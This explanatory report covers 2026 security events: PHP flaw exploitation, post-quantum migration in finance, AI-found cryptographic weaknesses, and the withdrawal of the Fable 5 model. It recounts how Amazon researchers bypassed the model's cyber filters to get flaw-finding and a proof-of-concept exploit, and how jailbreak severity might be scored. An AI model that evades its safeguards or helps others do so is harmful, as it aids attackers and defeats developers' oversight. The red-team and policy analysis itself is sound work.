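Defenders had prepared for months. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explained that Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, about the vulnerabilities, and that the biggest web hosts received fixes before their public release on 21 October. Those hosts could therefore avoid much of the usual delay between a fix's release and its installation. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that, after the public release, Cisco, Fortinet, Red Hat and other suppliers published advice about their own products, security firms added ways to detect attacks, and governments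 urged immediate patching.

Smaller operators had more trouble that day. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) described them trying to work out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had installed. Access to Mythos 5 would not have solved most of these staffing and record-keeping problems.

Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity began soon after the release. Whittaker thought that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

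Few of the attempts worked. Researchers often count attacks with decoys, which are servers they set up to be attacked and then watch. By 26 October, one network of decoys had received more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses, and a researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on his own decoys, which he had made easy to attack. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also noted that Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a claim linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws. Two days later, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts and two successes, both from one address.

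The most serious known case was much more targeted. The security company Dream reported that a suspected Chinese group had used the PHP flaws against a supplier's firewalls, then combined them with a Linux flaw to take full control. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the victims included servers affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls, with targets in four countries. By then, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed that attackers were using both flaws and had given federal agencies until that Thursday to patch, according to *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026).

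Thousands of crude attempts failed, while a capable group that adapted its attack to a particular firewall got in. This fits Maor's distinction between opportunists and determined attackers better than it fits Heon's forecast, in the SecurityWeek round-up, of "machine-speed" attacks that no human defender could match. Real attackers also seem to have needed more time than the hours it took in Anthropic's test. The first successful attacks on decoys came to light about five days after the fixes, which is still far less than 43 days.

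Whittaker credited the outcome to the early fixes and to the luck that these flaws were hard to exploit. Reliable exploitation was still possible. By 25 October, the security firm Trail of Bits had a working exploit that it kept private and that its chief executive called "production-grade". If a criminal group had built and used a similar exploit that week, the outcome could have been much worse. Private reporting might not protect the next piece of software as well, particularly if criminals find the flaw first.

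Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* on 23 November that another flaw had reopened the same route, so operators had to patch again. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the profession had overreacted. The urgency was justified, even though the feared mass break-ins had not appeared by the end of October. An organisation that took 43 days to install the October fixes would have finished on 3 December, and for nearly six weeks it would have relied on attackers failing to build what Trail of Bits had already built.

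## Is finance's preparation for quantum computers a useful guide?

The biggest web hosts avoided much of the PHP emergency because they received the fixes before the public did. Azimkhon Askarov had called for that kind of cooperation across finance months earlier, in *Finance survived the quantum threat by preparing early*. He cited the industry's preparations for quantum computers as evidence that it could act before a threat arrived.

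Finance's preparation for quantum computers is a partly useful guide. It shows how long connected organisations take to change their systems, and it produced replacements that later helped against a threat nobody had planned for. But banks have tested these replacements more than they have installed them, so it is too early to say that finance has survived any threat. Flawed software also has no ready-made replacement.

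### What Askarov argued

Askarov is co-chief executive of CONCRYT, and the technology site TechRadar Pro ran his article as a guest opinion. He probably wrote it in April 2026, about two months before Fable 5 came out, since he dates the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank to "this month" and describes Mythos as still restricted. The headline's warning that Mythos "won't make it so easy" is therefore about Mythos Preview, not the filtered model released to the public in June.

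He thought banks' older software had been safe partly because its flaws were expensive to find and exploit, and that a model like Mythos weakens that protection. Many institutions also share cloud providers and open-source code, so one flaw could affect a large part of the system. He wanted central banks, payment networks and suppliers to coordinate as they had over quantum computers, but over "months and quarters, not decades". He cited the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, who had told CBS News that the world lacked the tools to protect the international monetary system from cyber risks on this scale.

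Askarov advised companies to use AI to look for flaws continuously instead of once a quarter, to include AI providers when they assess their suppliers, and to run test attacks that assume an opponent with a leading model. The advice to look continuously has held up well, because a Mythos-class model can exploit some newly published flaws within hours. Since October, approved organisations have been able to use Mythos models for the test attacks.

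He also hoped that defenders would benefit, and thought the Glasswing partners' work could shift the balance back towards them if it spread through finance's suppliers. Anthropic's later figures support only part of this, because its models found flaws much faster than open-source maintainers patched them.

### What could a quantum computer break?

Banks use public-key cryptography to sign payment messages and to agree on secret keys. A bank signs a message with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This is safe as long as nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. To do that with RSA, a widely used method, an attacker would have to find the prime factors of a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem, and neither is practical for ordinary computers to solve.

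A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems with a procedure called Shor's algorithm. *Project Leap* (2025), by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, cites an estimate that a machine with fewer than a million imperfect qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) could do in under a week what would take an ordinary computer millennia. Nobody has built such a machine.

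Banks encrypt most of their data with symmetric methods, in which both sides share one key, and these are easier to protect against quantum computers. A quantum computer could search 2¹²⁸ possible keys in roughly 2⁶⁴ steps, but doubling the length of the key raises that to roughly 2¹²⁸ steps.

Banks have to replace public-key encryption well before a quantum computer can break it, because thieves can store encrypted data now and read it later. Suppose a bank's records must stay secret for 10 years, the bank takes five years to change its encryption, and the first capable machine arrives in 12 years. A record sent in year 4 under the old encryption must stay secret until year 14, but a thief who kept a copy could read it in year 12. The bank would have started too late, even though it finished seven years before the machine arrived. Signatures are less urgent, because a forger needs the machine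 at the time of the payment.

### What did Project Leap test?

Askarov's main example was Project Leap, which BIS ran with several central banks. BIS's *Project Leap* (2023) introduced the first phase, a collaboration with the Bank of France and the Deutsche Bundesbank. According to PYMNTS's *BIS-Led Collaboration Completes Successful Tests of Post-Quantum Cryptography in Payment System*, the partners sent test payment messages between servers in Paris and Frankfurt over an encrypted link. The link used a hybrid of traditional and quantum-resistant methods, so an eavesdropper would have to break both.

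For the second phase, the Bank of Italy and two network companies, Swift and Nexi-Colt, joined the project. They worked on T2, the system that settles large euro payments between banks. The partners took a common message, which moves a bank's money between accounts, and replaced its RSA signature with one from a quantum-resistant method called Dilithium.

T2 accepted messages with valid signatures and rejected one signed with the wrong key. The participants found that their different cryptographic software worked together more easily than they had expected. Checking a Dilithium signature took 209.9 milliseconds on average, compared with 28.1 for RSA. That is about 7.5 times as long, although BIS described the difference as at least an order of magnitude. The delay hardly matters for a single payment, but checking 50 signatures one after another would take 10.5 seconds instead of 1.4.

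Askarov wrote that the partners had used these signatures in an operational payment system. BIS used the same phrase, but the tests ran in a separate environment that could not affect live payments, and they covered only part of what a real payment needs.

| Part of the payment process | What the second phase used |
|---|---|
| Signature on the message | An early version of Dilithium |
| Signature on the envelope around the message | RSA |
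| Replies from T2 | RSA |
| Storage of private keys | Ordinary files instead of secure hardware |
| Certificates showing who owns each key | None |

Without certificates, T2 could not complete settlement, the step that transfers the money. The partners also hoped to test hybrid signatures, but T2's checking software could handle only one signature method per message, and they did not have the time or money to change it.

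The US standards agency NIST began searching for replacements in 2016 and approved three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce signatures. ML-DSA is the finished version of Dilithium. The Leap partners did not have time to test ML-DSA, which is the version banks will install, so they still need to repeat the work with it.

### How far had banks moved by late 2026?

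BIS called quantum computing "an imminent threat to today's financial system" only months before Askarov wrote that "the world's experts are sure that there is no threat". BIS and Mastercard both described finance's preparation as unfinished. BIS ended the Leap report by urging finance to "start the migration process", and Mastercard's *Migration to post quantum cryptography* (2025) advised financial institutions that they could start to prepare.

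There seem to be no public figures for how many banks have switched to post-quantum encryption. In *Why post-quantum encryption should be treated as critical infrastructure*, Melissa Chambers wrote in June 2026 that some financial institutions treated quantum computers as a live threat, while "too many others" were waiting for proof that the new methods worked. Chambers runs Sitehop, which sells encryption products, so she has a reason to stress the delay. But the official timetables also suggest that most of the work was still to come.

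Chambers summarised regulators' guidance as telling firms to inventory their cryptography by 2028, migrate critical systems by 2030 and migrate everything else by 2035. A bank that did not yet know where it used RSA could still have been on schedule in late 2026. BIS gives similar dates for Europe, where countries are due to start by the end of 2026 and finish critical systems by 2030. Australian lenders planned to add post-quantum cryptography to card payments by 2030, according to *Quantum computer-powered hackers the next cyber-threat for major banks* (2026).

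Some companies had gone beyond planning. HSBC and PayPal, for example, had jointly tested quantum-safe payments. But the new methods would not protect customers' payments until companies put them into everyday use. Finance had organised itself early, as Askarov said, and had a tested way to protect itself, but it had not yet faced the threat and was probably not ready for it.

### Would the same approach work for software flaws?

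A bank preparing for quantum computers knows which cryptography will break. It can list every system that uses RSA or elliptic curves and replace those algorithms with a few standard ones. Nobody can list undiscovered software flaws, and each one needs its own fix. Developers also add new flaws as they write new code, so a bank will never finish repairing its software the way it can finish replacing its cryptography.

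The organisations in Project Leap also lost nothing by publishing their work, because it was already widely known how a quantum computer would break RSA, and no attacker had one. Askarov praised this openness, but companies cannot be as open about software flaws that attackers could use today.

The practical difficulties are more alike. In the second phase of Project Leap, the signature-checking software did not match the version of Java on the existing system, so the partners needed a workaround. The three central banks had different set-ups, so each needed its own changes. BIS concluded that a successful migration would depend on suppliers updating their products in time. A bank trying to install an urgent security fix could run into all of these problems.

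Askarov's comparison is most helpful on the value of a software inventory. A bank that knows which software it uses, who supplies it and how to replace it can respond faster to many kinds of flaw. In October, some small operators lacked that knowledge and could not tell whether they used PHP. An inventory would have shown them which machines to fix, though it would not have found the PHP flaws.

The schedules are much harder to transfer. NIST took eight years to choose its first standards, and the regulators' last deadline falls 11 years later. Askarov expected models with abilities like Mythos's to spread within about a year. Finance could use its existing working groups and contacts to respond, but it would have to move faster than it had for quantum computers.

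### A weakness in the replacement methods

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found the attack using unreleased Claude models. The attack does not break either standard, but it makes the planned replacement for RSA look less certain than Askarov's account suggested.

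Both standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In one such problem, learning with errors, an attacker must find a set of unknown numbers from many equations whose answers are each off by a small random amount. Trial and error would soon find two unknowns, but there is no known practical method for finding hundreds. NIST's versions build many of these equations from a repeating pattern, which makes the keys smaller but also gives attackers a structure to exploit.

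Anthropic's attack exploits that structure and needs a large quantum computer. Its running time is "quasi-polynomial", so it grows much more slowly than that of older attacks as the problem gets bigger. The table uses invented formulas to show why such an attack can matter in theory and still be useless in practice. For a problem of size n, the older attack takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ n)²).

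| Size of the problem | Steps in the older attack | Steps in the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁴⁹⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 2,048 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2¹²¹⁰ |

The new attack is far slower at size 128, so it changes nothing for a system of that size. It is far faster at size 2,048, though still impossible to carry out. Designers normally respond to better attacks by making the problem bigger, but doubling the size from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the new attack's exponent by only a fifth.

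Anthropic had shared its results two weeks earlier with several members of a panel of cryptographers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack on the real standards "galactic", far beyond that of older attacks that were already impractical. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, also found that the work did not break lattice-based cryptography. However, the panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon and did not know whether the improvements would make the standards easier to break.

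The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break RSA with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It also recommended hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics, and systems that let operators replace one method quickly. Hybrids would be difficult to use in T2, which cannot yet check two signatures on one message. A central bank might reasonably have treated that limit as a temporary inconvenience before Anthropic's result, but it now has a stronger reason to pay for the change.

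### The warnings of December 2026

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. It advised them to list the public-key methods they used and to deal first with equipment that nobody could update. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the agency warned some equipment bought now might be impossible to secure later. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster switch.

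The NSA and two other US federal bodies said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but in a separate notice, the NSA described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". These statements are compatible if the officials expected a serious danger that had not yet reached most users. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, still recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

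*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advice to Anthropic's lattice papers. That would have been an odd reason to hurry, because the papers concerned the methods the NSA wanted people to adopt. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said that these discoveries had prompted the government's warning, were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

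The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. But both companies had expected to spend several more years moving to post-quantum cryptography and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. They would have little reason to accept that expense and disruption if they thought the older cryptography would remain safe for another decade.

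The joint statement left it unclear whether Bitcoin was affected. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to show that an owner has authorised a payment, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out that the statement neither named nor cleared that kind of mathematics. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

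These events weaken the contrast between a distant quantum threat and an immediate AI threat. AI can also expose weaknesses in the mathematics, and organisations may have months to respond instead of decades. But they strengthen Askarov's case for preparing early. NIST had developed its standards to resist quantum computers, and by December 2026 they were already available to replace methods in which AI had found other weaknesses. Without that work, governments could have told people to stop using vulnerable cryptography but not what to use instead.

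### BN254 and the money in Tornado Cash

On 6 December, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that an elliptic curve called BN254 "should now be treated as insecure". Several crypto privacy tools use this curve for zero-knowledge proofs. Molly White, who documents crypto failures on her site Web3 is Going Just Great, reported that the researchers considered the curve unsafe today, even against attackers without a quantum computer. The researchers did not explain the weakness or estimate the cost of an attack.

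The best-known tool affected is Tornado Cash, which hides the connection between a deposit and a later withdrawal. A user pays coins into a shared contract, then withdraws them to another address by proving that one of the deposits is theirs, without revealing which. The contract pays anyone whose proof passes its check, so someone who could forge a proof could take money without depositing any.

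Justin Drake, a researcher at the foundation, saw a "material chance" that an attacker could empty Tornado Cash with a single forged proof, for much less than the roughly $491 million it held at the time. Railgun and Privacy Pools, which use the same curve, held about $87 million and $9 million. The foundation said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were not affected.

Cryptographers already knew that BN254 was weaker than its designers had intended. It was supposed to offer 128-bit security, meaning the best attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The IETF draft *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026) puts it at no more than 100 bits because of improved attacks, and Zellic's *BN254 security level* estimates about 102. But even 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take around 40,000 years on a machine performing a billion billion steps per second. If an attacker can now break the curve in practice, someone must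 have found a much better method than those behind the published estimates.

White does not credit the discovery to AI. The warning came one day after the joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies had not named BN254. Any link between the warning and the statement is a guess until someone explains who found the weakness and how.

Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, so the curve will stay in use there for as long as the contracts hold money. The Ethereum Foundation advised users to withdraw over the coming weeks, but told them "do not panic and do not rush". Unlike users who heard in June that a new AI model might find flaws somewhere in DeFi, Tornado Cash depositors were warned about a specific contract, and revoking approvals would not protect their deposits.

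According to Zellic, the cryptocurrency Zcash also used BN254, but its developers moved to a different curve because of the earlier attacks. They had years of notice and could change their own system. The operators of T2 can change theirs too, even if it takes them a long time. Tornado Cash has no operator who can make the change, so every depositor has to hear the warning and withdraw before someone forges a proof.

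## How did security experts respond when the government had the model withdrawn?

Most of the security experts who spoke publicly opposed the order that took Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026. They argued that the reported bypass had produced ordinary defensive work, that weaker models could do the same, and that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers. The order probably was excessive, since no public evidence shows that the bypass unlocked the abilities that set Mythos-class models apart. But some experts understated how good those models are at writing exploits, and Anthropic's published test does not show what the bypass could have done against harder targets.

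### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the days after its release and found a way around its filters. They used it to get the model to find some flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of Anthropic's competitors. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening and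 the next morning.

Accounts of the next day conflict. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The security veteran Davi Ottenheimer quoted that remark in flyingpenguin's *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model* but found Anthropic's version more believable.

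The order came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. US export rules can treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

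The government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He thought it relied on powers not designed for public AI systems, especially when users only send requests to a model over the internet.

### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware summarised in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw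 the model, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the bypass.

Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, saying it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon but was treating a way of operating that weapon as a minor matter. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had refused to resolve the issue.

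CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that officials also worried foreign adversaries could find whatever American researchers had found. That was a reasonable concern, because Amazon's researchers had needed only a couple of days. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos.

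These arguments do not fully explain the order. Project Glasswing's members already used Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters, so a bypass of Fable 5's filters was no reason to restrict Mythos 5 as well. The order also singled out foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

Earlier suspicions about China may explain more of the government's decision. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after the government approved it. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access during their talks about the bypass, and a source close to the company said it had quickly cut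 off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

### What Moussouris found in Amazon's report

Katie Moussouris was apparently the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report when the controls took effect. She runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and she created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. Anthropic had sent her the report for her opinion before the order came.

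In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris called the order "misguided". She thought Fable 5 had done what defenders do every day: find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. She called this "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". She believed that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence, and that foreign models outside US export controls would soon have similar abilities.

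Moussouris had seen export rules cause this kind of harm before. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered the information defenders exchange when they report a flaw or respond to an attack. She joined the US delegation that later negotiated exemptions for defensive work.

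An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", which is irrelevant to whether she had read the report correctly. Her opinion does deserve some caution, because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer and the public cannot compare her summary with the report.

Moussouris also seems to have left an exploit out of her summary, though she mentioned scripts for testing repairs. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centred on Fable 5's ability to write "proofs of concept", which show that an attacker can use a flaw. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of a few known, minor flaws. On 30 June, the company acknowledged that the model had also written one proof of concept.

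Defenders often write demonstrations like this, so Moussouris was right that the work was useful for defence. But Fable 5's filters were meant to block exploit writing, and it appears they should have blocked at least one of the results.

### The open letter to the Commerce Secretary

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". In the letter, published on 14 June, he and the other signatories asked the government to lift the controls and to base any future limits on scientific evidence, a democratic process and transparent enforcement.

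SC Media counted 126 signers, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The signers included Joe Levy, chief executive of the security firm Sophos; Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the code-testing firm Veracode; Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer; and Moussouris. By 16 June, the total was close to 150.

The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good". They believed the bypass had only allowed a secure code review, which GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could also do. They warned that Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones, so the government was taking tools from defenders while attackers kept theirs.

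Stamos worried most about the example the order set. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," he told Axios. If the government could force a company to withdraw a model because it found flaws, other companies might remove abilities that defenders already relied on.

Most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report. They relied on Anthropic's statement, on what Moussouris had told colleagues and, in Stamos' case, on conversations with technical staff involved in the dispute. The number of signatures therefore shows how widely security leaders objected to the order, but adds little evidence about the bypass.

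Some security professionals criticised the letter. Ottenheimer opposed the government's order, but he accused some signatories of playing down Mythos' hacking abilities after presenting them as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other". He noted that most defenders could not use Mythos' full abilities because only Glasswing members had access to them.

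Korman had a point, because losing a model is dangerous for defenders only if it is better than the alternatives. Anthropic's Windows tests also weaken the claim "not uniquely good", since Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.8 at building exploits. The signatories would have had a stronger case if they had said only that the bypass did not release those exploit-building abilities.

They probably also overstated the immediate harm to defenders. The letter mentioned that Fable 5's filters were strict enough for security workers to joke about them on launch day. People who could not use the model for security before 12 June lost little security help when it was withdrawn, and Anthropic's other models remained available. Glasswing members lost more, and those outside the United States waited longer than the first US organisations to get Mythos 5 back.

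### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic later tested the letter's main technical claim. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. It also tried eight other models on the single exploit demonstration, and all of them produced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from 2025.

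Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back on sale. Outsiders cannot repeat the test without Amazon's report. Still, Stamos and Moussouris also thought other models would find the same flaws, and the government has not published evidence to the contrary.

The test also addresses only part of the government's concern. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. If those flaws were easy to find, weaker models would find them too, and the comparison would not show whether the same bypass could have led Fable 5 to flaws that other models miss. Anthropic said that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Testing that claim properly would require trying the bypass on difficult code and comparing the results with those of other models.

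A result that clears Fable 5 can also raise concerns about other models. Kahn (2026) noted in Fortune that an attacker could use the same behaviour to find flaws. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, opposed the controls and said he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. If weaker models can do that, the government had little reason to single out Fable 5, but it might reasonably have asked for better safeguards on all the models. Jassy had raised that broader concern with Bessent at the start.

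Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and it concerns the filters, not the comparison with weaker models. An outside test gives that opinion some support. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI estimated that a universal bypass of Fable 5 would cost at least $14,000, compared with under $300 for two rival models.

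### What Anthropic changed to bring the model back

Senior Anthropic staff had reached Washington by 14 June, but the first talks ended two days later without a deal. Anthropic and the government eventually agreed on changes to the filters and closer cooperation. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the model's answers in the remaining cases were not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well the classifier would handle a new technique.

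Even a 1% failure rate can matter if someone keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's monitoring would be more likely to detect a long series of them. The company's claim about the quality of the leaked answers is therefore as important as the 99% figure.

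Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so they can test both before a release.
- It will quickly report significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with other developers on a voluntary security standard.

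Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defence, and Anthropic had admitted that this one would flag more harmless coding requests. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* (July), she welcomed the model's return but pointed out that routine coding and debugging "is the daily work of defense". She expected that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos, so those that most needed help would have to rely on weaker models. She also thought other American developers would adopt oversensitive filters to avoid similar treatment.

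Her prediction about the filter was correct, though Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless requests the filter blocked. The company has since relaxed the filters and opened Mythos models to more defenders, so the damage was less lasting than she feared. Sacks was right that Anthropic could block the reported technique, but he did not mention how blocking it would hinder legitimate users. Neither side has shown that blocking it prevented an attack.

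### A severity scale for the next bypass

Developers had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was. Anthropic used the word "narrow" and the administration used "cyberweapon" to describe the same report. Anthropic therefore began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compared the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

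The draft, which Anthropic published in July, scores a bypass on four criteria. The last column shows what the public accounts of the Amazon case suggest about each one.

| Criterion | Question | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Anthropic said no further, while officials thought it exposed Mythos-level abilities |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack does it work on? | It revealed several flaws, but Anthropic called it narrow |
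| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models does an attack require? | Moussouris described several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Amazon found it within days |

The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, labelled informational, low, medium, high and critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula doesn't account for a danger, such as a bypass that reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

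Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every security scanner can already detect the flaw.

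The Amazon bypass was level 0 if Anthropic's test is right, however easily others could find it, but it could have scored much higher if officials were right that it exposed Mythos-level abilities. Both sides could have used the scale to focus on the same question, though it would not have settled the dispute. They could have tried the bypass on difficult flaws and compared Fable 5's results with those of weaker models before deciding whether to withdraw the model.

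The emphasis on capability gain suits Anthropic, which published the draft soon after making the same argument in its own defence. Measuring against other available models also creates an awkward incentive, because if one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, bypasses of other companies' models rate as less severe on this scale, even though attackers in general have become more dangerous.

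The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a different approach in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). It wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports of bypasses, reproduce them and test them on other companies' models. They would assess how many kinds of request a bypass works on, how dangerous the answers are, how many people could obtain the bypass, and whether it works only for a single answer or throughout a long task that the model carries out on its own. Anthropic's draft does not score that last factor separately. The government would then choose a response based on the assessment, from asking for a fix to cutting off public access.

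Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could still grade its own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers have a reason to understate their failures, and called for independent grading. This would take the decision away from the company whose model is at fault, although the officials doing the grading would need technical staff.

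On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a shared framework was "beginning to emerge" and urged other developers to join. There seems to be no public sign since then that another company or the US government has formally adopted the scale. Anthropic made a smaller change sooner, opening a programme through which anyone can report a cybersecurity bypass of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. The programme pays nothing, but researchers can warn other affected companies and publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

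## Did the feared wave of crypto thefts follow?

No investigator seems to have publicly attributed a crypto theft to Fable 5, whether through the bypass Amazon found or any other. Thefts were more frequent in the six months from June 2026 than in the five months before, but the rise began in March, before Anthropic had announced any Mythos-class model. Most of the money lost after the release was stolen from the exchange Binance in a single theft that began with a fake job interview.

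Egorov predicted that careless handling of keys and suppliers would remain the main danger, while Dedic predicted cheap attacks on small projects. The largest losses fit Egorov's forecast better. But evidence for Dedic's forecast would appear in the number of small thefts, and the firms that count those disagree on the number.

### What caused April's losses?

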